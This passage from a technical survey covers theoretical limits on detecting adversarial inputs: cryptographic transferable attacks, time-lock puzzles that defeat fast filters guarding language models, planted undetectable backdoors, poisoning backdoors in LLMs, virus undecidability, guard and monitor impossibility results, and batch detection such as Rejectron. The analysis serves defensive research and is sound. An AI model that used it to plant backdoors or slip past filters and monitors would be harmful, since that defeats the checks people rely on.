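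If the points were unencrypted, a detector would find that half of them lay close to the line. Encryption hides this, because a secure scheme makes the encryption of a point near the line indistinguishable from that of any other point. The attacker also needs the unencrypted examples to learn where the line is.

In the formal theorem, the attacker has size 1,000/ε^1.3 and the defender has size at most 1/(100ε²). With these constants, the attacker is smaller than the defender only if ε is below about 0.00000007.

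Unlike image classification, the circle task has many correct answers for each input, because the labels are encrypted with randomisation. The three-way theorem assumes one correct label, so it doesn't apply here. Another difference is that the attacker chooses unusually hard inputs instead of perturbing existing ones. A defender with ten times as many examples could reduce the 5% error to about 0.5%.

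### Which tasks can have such attacks

Głuch and colleagues proved a converse. Any task with a transferable attack contains a cryptographic ingredient, namely a pair of distributions that are easy to sample and statistically far apart, but that no circuit up to the defender's size can distinguish.

The pair consists of clean batches and attack batches, which the defender can't distinguish by definition. The proof shows that they are far apart by comparing an accurate classifier's labels with the true ones. The classifier usually makes few errors on a clean batch and many on an attack batch. This test requires the true labels, which a real detector lacks.

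In standard cryptography, such pairs exist if and only if there are pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into a long string that looks random. That equivalence doesn't automatically carry over here, because sampling these batches requires examples from the task. The converse is also of little use for the weak attacks that the three-way theorem provides, because with that theorem's probabilities it guarantees a total variation distance of only about 0.05. Distributions that close are hard to tell apart even without cryptography.

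Transferable attacks are impossible for some tasks. If the true labelling rule belongs to a known class with VC dimension d, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and its size grows only as a fixed power of d/ε. The defence examines many inputs together, using an algorithm explained in a later section. The batch must contain about d log²d / ε³ inputs, which is more than a million times d at an error rate of 1%. The encrypted attack doesn't contradict this result, even though lines through the centre of a circle have a VC dimension of only 2, because a defender of size 1/ε² is too small to read so large a batch.

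This defence doesn't automatically apply to photographs, even though neural networks of fixed size usually have finite VC dimension. It assumes that the defender can quickly find a rule in the class that fits the training examples. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, in a related setting, that this assumption fails for classes rich enough to contain cryptographic functions.

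### Filters that run faster than the model

The circle attack works only when the defender has too little data, but a defender can also fail because it has too little time to check each input. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters that screen text prompts before they reach a language model.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long chain of calculations to open, even with many processors. It constructs a language model that can open puzzles hidden in its prompts. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzles or distinguish these prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle and that the filter must let most of them through.

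Slower filters also fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model publishes a key for the attacker to use. These results cover every filter whose running time is polynomial in the key length.

Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but say that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, in which thieves used a flaw once regarded as theoretical to steal over $60 million.

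The theorem covers only text prompts. A similar result for images would matter most for a small detector that uses little compute and guards a much larger model. It would not apply to Counter-Attack or to Tramèr's detector, which run the classifier many times on each image.

### Undetectable backdoors

An attacker who trains the classifier can put the cryptography into the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell advice on which low-order digits of an application to change to get the loan approved.

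One of their two main constructions uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the label if the signature is valid. The key's owner can therefore change the label of any input by replacing a small part of it with a valid signature.

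Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to the classifier's full code. Seeing existing backdoored inputs doesn't help to create new ones. But the signature check is visible in the code, so an inspector could notice that the model has a backdoor.

The inspector could also recognise backdoored inputs, because a clean input almost never carries a valid signature. Counter-Attack's search would also work against the basic form of this backdoor. Changing almost any bit of the signature makes it invalid, so the search quickly finds a nearby input with the original label. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor survive such small changes.

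Their other main construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the network's weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that sends each input through a fixed layer of random weights and cosine functions and trains only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows the method exactly but draws the random weights from a special distribution. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every feature, which flips the label. Telling the special weights from ordinary ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should resist quantum computers.

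Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can easily copy this backdoor by subtracting one from the other to get the secret vector. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe it as a proof of concept, since in most modern networks training changes all the layers after random initialization. They leave open whether the backdoor can survive that training.

Undetectable backdoors also limit which networks can be certified as robust. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer could produce classifiers that no fast test could tell apart from them but that had an adversarial perturbation for every input. A fast certifier that approved the honest classifiers and never approved a vulnerable one would distinguish the two, so no such certifier can exist. For such a training method, robust networks would exist but no fast method could certify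 most of them, although a correct certificate for a particular network would still be valid.

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the classifier's answers, which stops perturbations much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on clean inputs. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because they also proved that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a similar size, to compute the same function but stay unchanged under gradient descent.

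Attackers who can only add mislabelled training examples have less power. Kaneko observes that if ordinary training can install a secret trigger rule from such examples, training is a way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and recover the rule. This means an attacker can't use this method to install a trigger that is too hard to learn.

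Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. This limit does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, because the trainer controls the random numbers or the weights directly. Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, and obtaining them may be the harder problem.

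### Cryptography against the defender and for it

Robustness can be computationally hard to achieve even when the trainer is honest. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a simple linear rule labels clean inputs correctly and a robust classifier exists, but learning one appears infeasible.

The inputs look like normally distributed noise in all but a few hidden directions. The two classes are far apart along those directions, so a classifier that uses them can tolerate large perturbations. But the directions are hard to find, because the data along them match normally distributed noise in mean, variance and many other averages.

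The proof covers learners that use only approximate averages over the data, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Even to withstand small perturbations, such a learner must query a number of averages that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Other learners might do better in principle, though Bubeck and colleagues consider that unlikely. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), bases the difficulty of robust learning on a standard cryptographic assumption instead. The robust classifier in its new task tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves.

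These results don't rule out efficient detectors, because Tramèr's conversion from a detector to a classifier may be slow. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a task in which cryptography makes detection easy. They take any task with a vulnerable classifier and attach a short digital signature to each input. The new classifier rejects an input if its signature is invalid and otherwise labels it as the original classifier would.

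An attacker who changes the original part of the input has to forge a new signature, which is computationally infeasible. Replacing only the signature is useless because the label stays correct. Each input also carries the public key for checking its signature, so an attacker might try to substitute their own. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the key with an error-correcting code, so that the attacker can't change it to a different key within the budget. An attacker with unlimited time could still forge a signature, so small successful perturbations exist even though no efficient attacker can find them.

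Garg and colleagues obtained a similar gap for classifiers that cannot reject inputs. In one task with two labels, efficient attackers almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited computing power raise the error to about 1/2. Garg and colleagues also proved that any such gap requires hard computational problems, because attackers who could solve typical NP problems quickly could find the perturbations too.

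### Do photographs resemble these tasks?

Human vision is the best evidence that these results don't apply to photographs. The brain labels slightly altered photographs efficiently, so doing so can't require the enormous computation that Degwekar and colleagues built into their task with the erased bit. A transferable attack on photographs would also have to defeat every defender of the relevant size, including any that could see as people do. Photographs have no obvious counterpart to the circle task's encrypted examples or to Garg and colleagues' signatures.

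Human vision is weaker evidence about how hard robust classifiers are to learn. In Bubeck and colleagues' task, the robust classifier is easy to run once the hidden directions are known, but finding them is hard. The brain might likewise rely on structure that evolution took a very long time to find. The difficulty of learning could explain why classifiers have remained vulnerable for years, but so could researchers not having found the right method yet. The steady improvement in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 somewhat supports the second explanation.

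Garg and colleagues give a more general reason to take computational hardness seriously. An attacker can alter a high-dimensional input in exponentially many ways, which leaves room for a large gap between the perturbations that exist and those an efficient search can find. This applies to photographs as much as to artificial data. The gap could help either side, since an attacker might fail to find a perturbation or a detector might fail to recognise one.

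Adversarial images often fool models other than the one they were made for, and Głuch and colleagues suggest that this transfer might be a sign of a computationally complex task. This is weak evidence, because fooling several similar models is much easier than defeating every possible defender while evading every detector. Their paper also cites a finding by Tramèr and colleagues that transfer between different types of model is not guaranteed.

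A dishonest trainer can backdoor a classifier for any kind of data by adding a signature check, and the backdoor for random Fourier features also works with any data distribution. Anyone who accepts a classifier or detector from an untrusted source therefore risks a backdoor, even if photographs contain nothing like cryptography.

The three-way theorem applies to photographs in the simple case where each has one correct label out of two, but nobody knows which of the three outcomes holds. Głuch and colleagues suggest finding out by training neural networks to play the attacker and the defender in their game, but they have not run such an experiment. If the defender won often enough, its strategy would be a working defence.

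## Comparison with proofs about detecting malicious code

The cryptographic results limit detectors that have too little time or data. The limit for computer viruses is stronger. Researchers have proved that no program can recognise all of them, however long it runs. The best-known proof relies on a virus's ability to run the detector and act on the result. An image cannot do this, so the limit does not apply to perturbed images, although a form of it does apply when an image carries instructions to a system that runs programs.

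### Cohen's contradiction

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly changed. Cohen tested one on a Unix system with the administrators' permission. In each of five trials, it gave him full control of the system in under an hour.

To prove that no program detects every virus, suppose that a perfect detector D exists. Given any program, D always finishes, and it outputs "virus" if the program is a virus and "clean" if not. Someone could then write a program, CV, that works as follows:

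1. Run D on the code of CV.
2. If D outputs "virus", stop.
3. If D outputs "clean", infect another program.

If D outputs "virus", CV stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D outputs "clean", CV infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect.

In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur describe a gap in this argument that Franz Steinparz found in 1991. If D is a virus, CV infects something by running D in step 1, so the output "virus" is correct. Cohen's later proof avoids this gap. It uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had proved undecidable in the 1930s.

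Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a simple proof that no program can detect viruses perfectly. He takes any program P and redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of files, so that it can't infect anything. He then adds an instruction that infects a real file once P has finished. The modified program is a virus exactly when P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

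Cohen argued that watching a program's behaviour does not remove the difficulty of detecting viruses. His example is a compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs. A compiler meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, but it does this only when given particular source code. To know in advance whether an input will trigger this behaviour, the detector must recognise a virus in the input, which is the original problem.

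### Rice's theorem

Virus detection is one example of a much wider limit. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied programs that list whole numbers, such as all the even ones. He proved that if some listable sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether the set it lists has that property. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program's list will ever include the number 7.

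Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes. Questions about a program's text can be easy, such as whether it has more than 100 lines or contains a certain string of bytes. Rice also noted that special methods exist for particular programs.

In *Construction of Countably Infinite Programs That Evade Malware/Non-Malware Classification*, Liagkou, Nastou and colleagues (2025) point out that Rice's theorem does not apply directly to malware, because malware does damage through its actions, regardless of the result it computes. They define malware as a program that performs certain sequences of actions, each of which may be harmless by itself, and prove that detecting it is also undecidable.

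*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to actions. Suppose a rule permits programs that do nothing and forbids some program q. For any machine M, one can write a program that simulates M without acting, then behaves like q if M halts. This program breaks the rule exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that always recognised forbidden programs would solve the halting problem. If the rule forbids doing nothing, the same proof works with a permitted program in place of q.

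### A virus that no algorithm detects

Cohen's argument produces a different program for each detector, and another detector might recognise that program easily. He wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some particular method. One of his example viruses marked infected files with the first line "1234567", so a scanner only had to look for that line. An attacker who knew about the scanner could evade it by shortening the line to "123456".

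*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) gives an exception, a single virus W that no algorithm detects without error, even if the algorithm's designer has a copy of W and has analysed it completely. Each copy of W contains a subroutine that determines whether the copy stops or spreads. In the copy that Chess and White print, the subroutine always makes the copy spread. When W spreads, it replaces the subroutine with a random program.

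Let C be any algorithm meant to detect W. The random program could be C, so some possible program s runs C on its own code, stops if C flags it, and otherwise spreads. If C flags s, then s never spreads, so s is not a copy of W and the alarm is false. If C does not flag s, then s spreads as a copy of W, and C has missed it.

The result also holds under a looser definition of detection, in which C must flag every copy of W and must not flag virus-free programs, but may give any answer on programs infected with other viruses. C still fails on s, because a flagged s never spreads and so contains no virus of any kind. Chess and White also describe a version of W that replaces random numbers with a counter that works through all possible programs.

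They expected little practical effect. No user would object if a scanner flagged s, which is almost identical to a working virus.

### Why the argument fails for images

The contradiction arises because CV changes its behaviour in response to D's output. An image has no behaviour to change, so its true label and the classifier's output for it stay the same whatever the detector outputs.

An adaptive attacker designs an image around a known detector, much as CV is designed around D. But a program like CV can be written for every virus detector, whereas an image that defeats a given image detector may not exist. In the example on a line, the detector that accepts only the points 0 and 1 withstands every attack with a budget below 1, even when the attacker knows how it works.

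The number of images of a fixed size is also finite, so a table could list the answer to any well-defined yes-or-no question about them. For greyscale images of 2 by 2 pixels, the table would have 2^32 entries, or about 4.3 billion, and take up about half a gigabyte at one bit per entry.

For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of entries is

256^3072 = 2^24576 ≈ 1.3 × 10^7398.

Nobody could store this table, because the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms. Even a table limited to images within one 8-bit step of a single photograph would have up to 3^3072 entries, or about 10^1466.

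The halting problem is also decidable for real computers, because their memory is finite. Evans considers a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which can be in 2^131072 states, a number with 39,457 digits. A program that runs for more steps than that without outside input must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so in principle we could find out whether it halts by waiting long enough.

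More importantly, an ordinary image classifier, unlike an arbitrary program, always finishes after a known number of steps. Checking whether a perturbation within a given budget can change its label is therefore decidable even with no limit on the size of images and networks, although it is NP-complete.

A lookup table also requires the property to depend on the image alone. For a fixed classifier, a computer with enough time could determine whether the label changes within ε of each image. A table of wrong labels would need a true label for every image, including static and blends of a cat and a dog, where people may disagree or see nothing. No table can record whether somebody altered an image, because the same pixels might come from a camera or an attacker, and this limit is statistical and unrelated to undecidability.

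### Viruses of bounded length

Real virus scanners search for known viruses in files of limited size. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) studies how hard this narrower task is by constructing a mutating virus whose detector could be used to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

Each copy of the virus carries the formula, a counter that starts at 0, and a flag that starts as false. When the virus copies itself, it reads the counter's binary digits as true-or-false values for the variables. If these values satisfy the formula, the flag becomes true in the new copy and stays true in all later copies. The counter goes up by 1 with each copy until it reaches 2^N, where N is the number of variables.

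For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and (not x₀)", the virus produces four new copies before the counter stops:

| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula satisfied? | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | No | False |
| 1 | True | False | No | False |
| 2 | False | True | Yes | True |
| 3 | True | True | No | True |

The detector must now decide whether a program with the counter at 4 and the flag set to true descends from the original virus. The program does, because the formula can be satisfied. If the formula were "x₀ and (not x₀)", the flag would never become true, and no descendant would look like this program. A fast and perfectly reliable detector would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

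Spinellis's reduction from satisfiability proves that detection is at least as hard as every problem in NP. For detection to be NP-complete, every "yes" answer must also have a short proof. For the virus Spinellis constructs, values that satisfy the formula are such a proof. His paper does not show that a short proof exists for every mutating virus of bounded length. A full list of the copies between the original virus and a suspect program may not be short enough, because it can be exponentially long.

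The difficulty disappears if the detector is allowed to make harmless mistakes. Spinellis points out that a scanner could report every program of this form, whatever the values of its counter and flag, in time proportional to the program's length. Some of the reported programs would not descend from the original, but few users would mind because those programs would also copy themselves.

### How the two problems differ

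A virus detector has to predict what a program will do, which may depend on a computation of unlimited length. A detector for perturbed images can run the classifier to get its label, and the hard part is deciding whether that label is right.

The two attackers also have to preserve different things. A malware author can change a program's appearance completely, but the program must still run and do its damage. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) notes that checking this often requires running each new variant in isolation. Rullo also argues that malware allows fewer acceptable changes than images because its features are discrete. Altering one byte can break a program, whereas changing a pixel value by one step always leaves a valid image. But malware authors have no perturbation budget, and can reorder functions, encrypt code or add any number of instructions that do nothing.

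A perturbation budget makes it easy to check whether one image is a permitted variant of another, because a computer only has to compare their pixels. By contrast, Cohen proved that no algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent. If an algorithm D could do so, someone could write two programs that both run D on the pair. If D outputs "equivalent", one program prints 1 and the other prints 0. If D outputs "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. D is therefore wrong in both cases. Most guarantees for image detectors depend on a budget, and they lose the advantage of easy checking against an attacker who can use stickers or projected light.

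"Malicious" is hard to define in both fields. Cohen's definition of a virus is precise but does not require harm. He describes a virus that asks the user's permission and compresses programs, which could save more than half the space they occupy. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements on web pages, which might be malware, an ad blocker that the owner wants, or a trade-off the user has knowingly accepted. With images, people usually agree on whether a picture shows a cat, but nobody can write down a rule that gives the right label for every picture, so a proof about wrong labels has to take the true labels as given.

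Obfuscation means disguising a program's code without changing what the program does. Malware authors often encrypt the harmful part and have the program decrypt it when it runs. Defenders can then look for the decrypted code. PolyUnpack, one of the tools that Selçuk and colleagues review, compares the instructions a program executes with those in its original file and records any new ones. It found hidden code in many samples that a tool based on known patterns had missed. An adversarial perturbation acts on the classifier directly, without ever turning into something easier to recognise.

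Running a suspicious program in isolation can expose its behaviour, but malware may stay inactive until a certain date or a command from the network. Selçuk and colleagues describe MineSweeper, a tool that searches for conditions that would activate hidden code. It found them in every malware sample in its test, taking between 2 and 28 minutes. The equivalent for an image is to run the classifier on it and withhold the output. This reveals the label immediately but doesn't show whether the label is correct.

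Isolation can also mean cutting a system off from all outside programs. Cohen concluded that this was the only policy known to be provably safe against viruses, but that it was unacceptable to anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. The equivalent for images is a detector that rejects every image.

Chess and White observe that every widely used scanner would flag an enormous number of harmless files that have never existed on anyone's computer, and that nobody minds these false alarms. They asked theorists for a definition of detection that counts false alarms only on programs people actually have. Similarly, robust risk with detection counts rejections of clean images in proportion to how often those images occur, so a detector can reject static without penalty if no user ever submits it.

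The remaining false alarms are harder to avoid for images than for viruses. A long, distinctive string of bytes from a virus will rarely appear in an unrelated program, though Spinellis warns that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music probably contains any given four-byte pattern. But a detector that accepts only images with a provably stable label would reject many ordinary photographs, as the verification tests described earlier showed.

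Selçuk and colleagues also describe a detector that searches programs for typical malicious behaviour, such as sending mass emails. It recognised all 14 variants of two email worms and raised no false alarms on the harmless programs it could analyse. However, it missed a third worm because of a limitation in the prototype, and the test used existing malware not designed to evade it. Such strong results are compatible with undecidability, but they do not show how a detector would perform against an adaptive attacker.

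### When an image carries instructions

Undecidability can return if an image causes a computer to run a program. Spinellis mentions that a flaw in the software that opens an image file may let the computer execute part of the file as code. Attackers can also use images to influence AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and these agents carry out tasks by running programs and using other software. Whether an image is harmful may then depend on what a program will do.

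Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem for language models in *LLM Censorship*. They use "semantic censorship" for filters that block text because of its meaning or effects rather than its form. A model's output can describe a program, and by Rice's theorem, no filter can decide for every program whether it behaves acceptably. They concede that this does not strictly apply to outputs of limited length or computers with limited memory.

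They therefore proved another result for text of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its output with any reversible code the user chooses, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse. If a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version that the user can decode. But for any forbidden text and any permitted text, some reversible code turns the first into the second. For example, the filter can't rule out that "Have a nice day" encodes instructions for making a weapon. To be consistent, it must therefore permit everything or forbid everything.

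The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because a code designed to turn one set of instructions into a greeting must already contain those instructions, so the user would learn nothing new. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually don't know the forbidden text in advance and would need a general method, such as encryption. The argument also requires a user who decodes the output, whereas an ordinary adversarial image has to fool a fixed classifier without being decoded.

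### Exact guards

Amer and colleagues define an exact guard as a language model filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They show that if the model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the set of forbidden texts is decidable. For such a model, an exact guard can enforce a ban on a fixed list of phrases, but not a ban on programs that would ever delete a file.

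When the forbidden set is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could in principle add a list of corrections and get a guard that makes no errors, which is impossible. For the same reason, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

For any limit on the length of the output, an exact guard exists, because a table can list the finitely many forbidden texts. But if the forbidden set is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the correct table for every limit. Even if the set is decidable, an exact guard may be too slow to use, as the time-lock puzzles in the previous section illustrate.

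A similar distinction applies to images that carry programs. Suppose an agent with unlimited time and memory runs any program it finds in an image. For each image size, a correct table of the harmful images exists, but no algorithm can produce these tables for all sizes.

Individual entries can also be impossible to prove correct. Liagkou and colleagues use a known abstract machine with 7,910 states that can't be proved either to halt or to run forever from the standard axioms of mathematics. With two rules per state, a description of the machine takes about 30 kilobytes. That is too large for a CIFAR-10 image, which holds 3 kilobytes, but it would fit in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds about 150 kilobytes. Such an image could contain an instruction for the agent to run the machine and delete the user's files if it halts. The table has a correct entry for this image, but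 nobody could prove from those axioms which entry is correct.

The proof by Amer and colleagues for harmful instructions requires a recipient that carries out every encoded program exactly, without limits on time or memory. Real agents are far from meeting this condition. Amer and colleagues caution that an agent does not meet it merely because it reads documents or can be tricked by instructions hidden in them. The same caution applies to an agent that looks at images.

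The theorems of Glukhov et al. and Amer et al. concern text or program outputs, and they put no lower bound on a filter's average error. Amer et al. show why undecidability can't provide one. For any pattern of use, some finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of a model's output. A guard could pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and it would wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. Compiling the list might be infeasible, but undecidability alone does not make frequent errors unavoidable.

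A low average error offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the errors. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time and causes a $1 million loss with each success. The expected loss is then at least $50 per use, however well the guard performs on ordinary requests. Robust risk is defined by the worst case for the same reason.

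### Stopping actions

Stopping a harmful action can be easier than predicting it. Given a fixed list of harmful actions, no algorithm can always predict from a program's text whether it will reach one of them. Amer and colleagues define a monitor as a system that watches a program while it runs and can stop it before its next action. If the monitor sees every action and can stop each one in time, it can enforce a ban on the listed actions exactly, without this prediction, by stopping the program only when its next action is on the list.

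Monitors can also enforce some rules about sequences of actions. A monitor could let a program read a password file but stop it from sending data over the network afterwards. An exact monitor exists whenever an algorithm can decide which finite sequences are forbidden. This helps with malware as Liagkou and colleagues define it, because the monitor can stop the last step of a harmful sequence even though no detector can always predict that step.

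A monitor could block every payment an agent tries to make above a certain amount, whether the instruction came from the user or from a perturbed image, without having to detect the perturbation. But if the harm lies in the content of a message or file, the monitor must judge that content before the agent delivers it. If the rule about content is undecidable, no monitor can apply it correctly in every case.

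A monitor can do little with a plain image classifier, because the classifier's only action is to output a label, and every label is correct for some images. In a self-driving car, a monitor could enforce a fixed top speed exactly, but to enforce the limit on a road sign, it would first have to read the sign correctly.

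## Detectors that examine many images together

A detector that examines many images together may find an attack that it could not detect from any single image. Several limits from the earlier sections cover only decisions about one image at a time, so they do not apply to such a detector.

### What a batch reveals

In the earlier example with four possible images, the best detector for single images rejects images 3 and 4, which make up 70% of attacked images and 30% of clean ones. Suppose 25 independent images arrive together, either all clean or all attacked. A detector that flags the batch when at least 13 of them are image 3 or 4 misses fewer than 2% of attacked batches and flags fewer than 2% of clean ones. In general, if two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between batches drawn from them approaches 1 as the batches grow.

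Larger batches don't help if attacked images have exactly the same distribution as clean ones, or if the difference is computationally infeasible to detect, as in the transferable attacks of Głuch and colleagues. Flagging a batch also doesn't identify which of its images the attacker changed.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that a detector can catch only by examining many images together. Practical classifiers make some mistakes, and an attacker who finds a misclassified image can send it thousands of times. A detector that judges each image separately and accepts the first copy will accept all the others. The error rate on the attacker's inputs can then be close to 100%, however rare such mistakes are on clean images.

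### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a learner facing arbitrary inputs must be allowed to reject some of them, because the training data may contain nothing like them. The learner must also see the unlabelled test inputs, because otherwise it can't detect a recurring mistake.

They call their model PQ learning. The learner gets n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled examples from a test distribution Q, which an attacker may choose. It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs to accept. Two quantities measure its performance:

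- The error on Q is the probability that the system accepts an input from Q and mislabels it.
- The rejection rate on P is the probability that it rejects an input from P.

Given enough examples, a PQ learner must, with high probability, keep the sum of the two below any chosen ε. This must hold for every P and Q, as long as the true labelling rule belongs to a known class and is the same for both distributions. The definition sets no perturbation budget, so Q may contain any inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of spammers who get explicit pictures past a filter by covering part of them with a large coloured rectangle.

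As in robust risk with detection, rejecting an attacked input does not count as an error. The rejection rate on Q can't have a fixed limit, because the system should reject every input in a batch of meaningless ones. But the rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If the system rejects 2% of inputs from P and the distance is 0.1, it rejects at most 12% of inputs from Q.

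PQ learning avoids the negative results of Fang and colleagues, described earlier, because their learner sees only normal data.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for test inputs whose labels the training data leave open. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that labels every training example correctly. Accept all inputs for now.
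2. Among the rules in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the true rule assigns class 1 to some interval and class 0 to everything else. The training examples 4, 5 and 6 are in class 1, while 1, 2 and 9 are in class 0. The classifier h assigns class 1 to the interval from 4 to 6. The true interval runs from 2.5 to 7, so h misclassifies 3, and an attacker can exploit that mistake.

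The test batch contains 1.5, 2, 4.5, 5.5, 9.5 and five copies of 3. The rule "class 1 from 3 to 6" also fits the training data, and it disagrees with h on the five copies of 3, which are half of the batch. Rejectron therefore rejects all numbers from 3 up to but not including 4. No other interval that fits the training data disagrees with h on the remaining test inputs, so the algorithm stops. The classifier is still wrong about 6.5, but the attacker didn't send that number.

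Few errors remain when the algorithm stops. The true rule fits the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h mislabelled more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those mislabelled inputs, so the algorithm could not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

Rejectron accepts most clean inputs because it never rejects a training example. If the class has a low VC dimension and there are enough training examples, a region that contains none of them will rarely contain many new inputs from P.

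The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and replaces any number of n clean test inputs with anything. For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron accepts and mislabels at most a share ε of the resulting test inputs, and would reject at most a share ε of the original clean ones, where

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

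For d = 10 and δ = 1%, ε is about 17% with 10,000 examples and 2% with a million. Głuch and colleagues use this algorithm as the basis of their defence for classes of bounded VC dimension.

In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, so halving it takes about twice as much data, whereas halving Rejectron's ε takes about four times as much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, any learner needs at least on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many test inputs.

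The defender must therefore collect many of the attacker's inputs before the guarantee applies. This suits systems that process images in batches or review them later. For example, a website could check each day's uploads overnight, but by then it would have shown some of the attacked ones. The guarantee limits only the share of errors, so a single attacked image in a large batch can get through.

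Noisy labels weaken the guarantee further. If the best rule in the class mislabels a share η of inputs from both distributions, no learner can guarantee that both the error on Q and the rejection rate on P are below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is about 3.5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker found one image that the classifier mislabelled and made 3,000 near copies, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 steps on a 256-step scale. The defender trained a second model to tell training images from test images and rejected the test images that this model confidently identified as such. With a suitable threshold, this method rejected few clean images and left few errors, while SelectiveNet, a detector that examines each image separately, failed on the copies. This was a mild test, however, because thousands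 of near copies are easy to recognise as a group.

### Faster algorithms for known training distributions

Step 2 of Rejectron can take too long. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) notes that PQ learning for arbitrary P is hard even for halfspaces, which are rules that divide inputs with a flat boundary. Researchers believe that this problem takes time exponential in √N, where N is the number of values in each input.

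Goel and colleagues found faster algorithms by assuming that P has a known, simple form, such as a normal distribution or uniformly random bits. Their method compares averages to find outliers, then removes them. Suppose clean inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker replaces 10% of a batch with the number 10. The average square in the batch rises from about 1 to about 11. The algorithm can then reject numbers further than 5 from zero, which removes the attacker's inputs and fewer than one in a million clean ones. When each input contains many numbers, the algorithm repeats this for any polynomial in those numbers whose average square is suspiciously high.

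For halfspaces and normally distributed inputs without label noise, the running time is N raised to a power that grows like log(1/ε). With label noise, the exponent is roughly 1/ε⁴, which is about 10,000 when ε is 10%. The algorithm is "efficient" only in the sense that the exponent does not depend on N.

The word "tolerant" in their title refers to a related setting in which the learner may reject the whole batch if its distribution has changed. Earlier algorithms could reject a batch even after a tiny, harmless change. Goel and colleagues' algorithms accept the batch if the total variation distance between its distribution and the training distribution is at most about ε.

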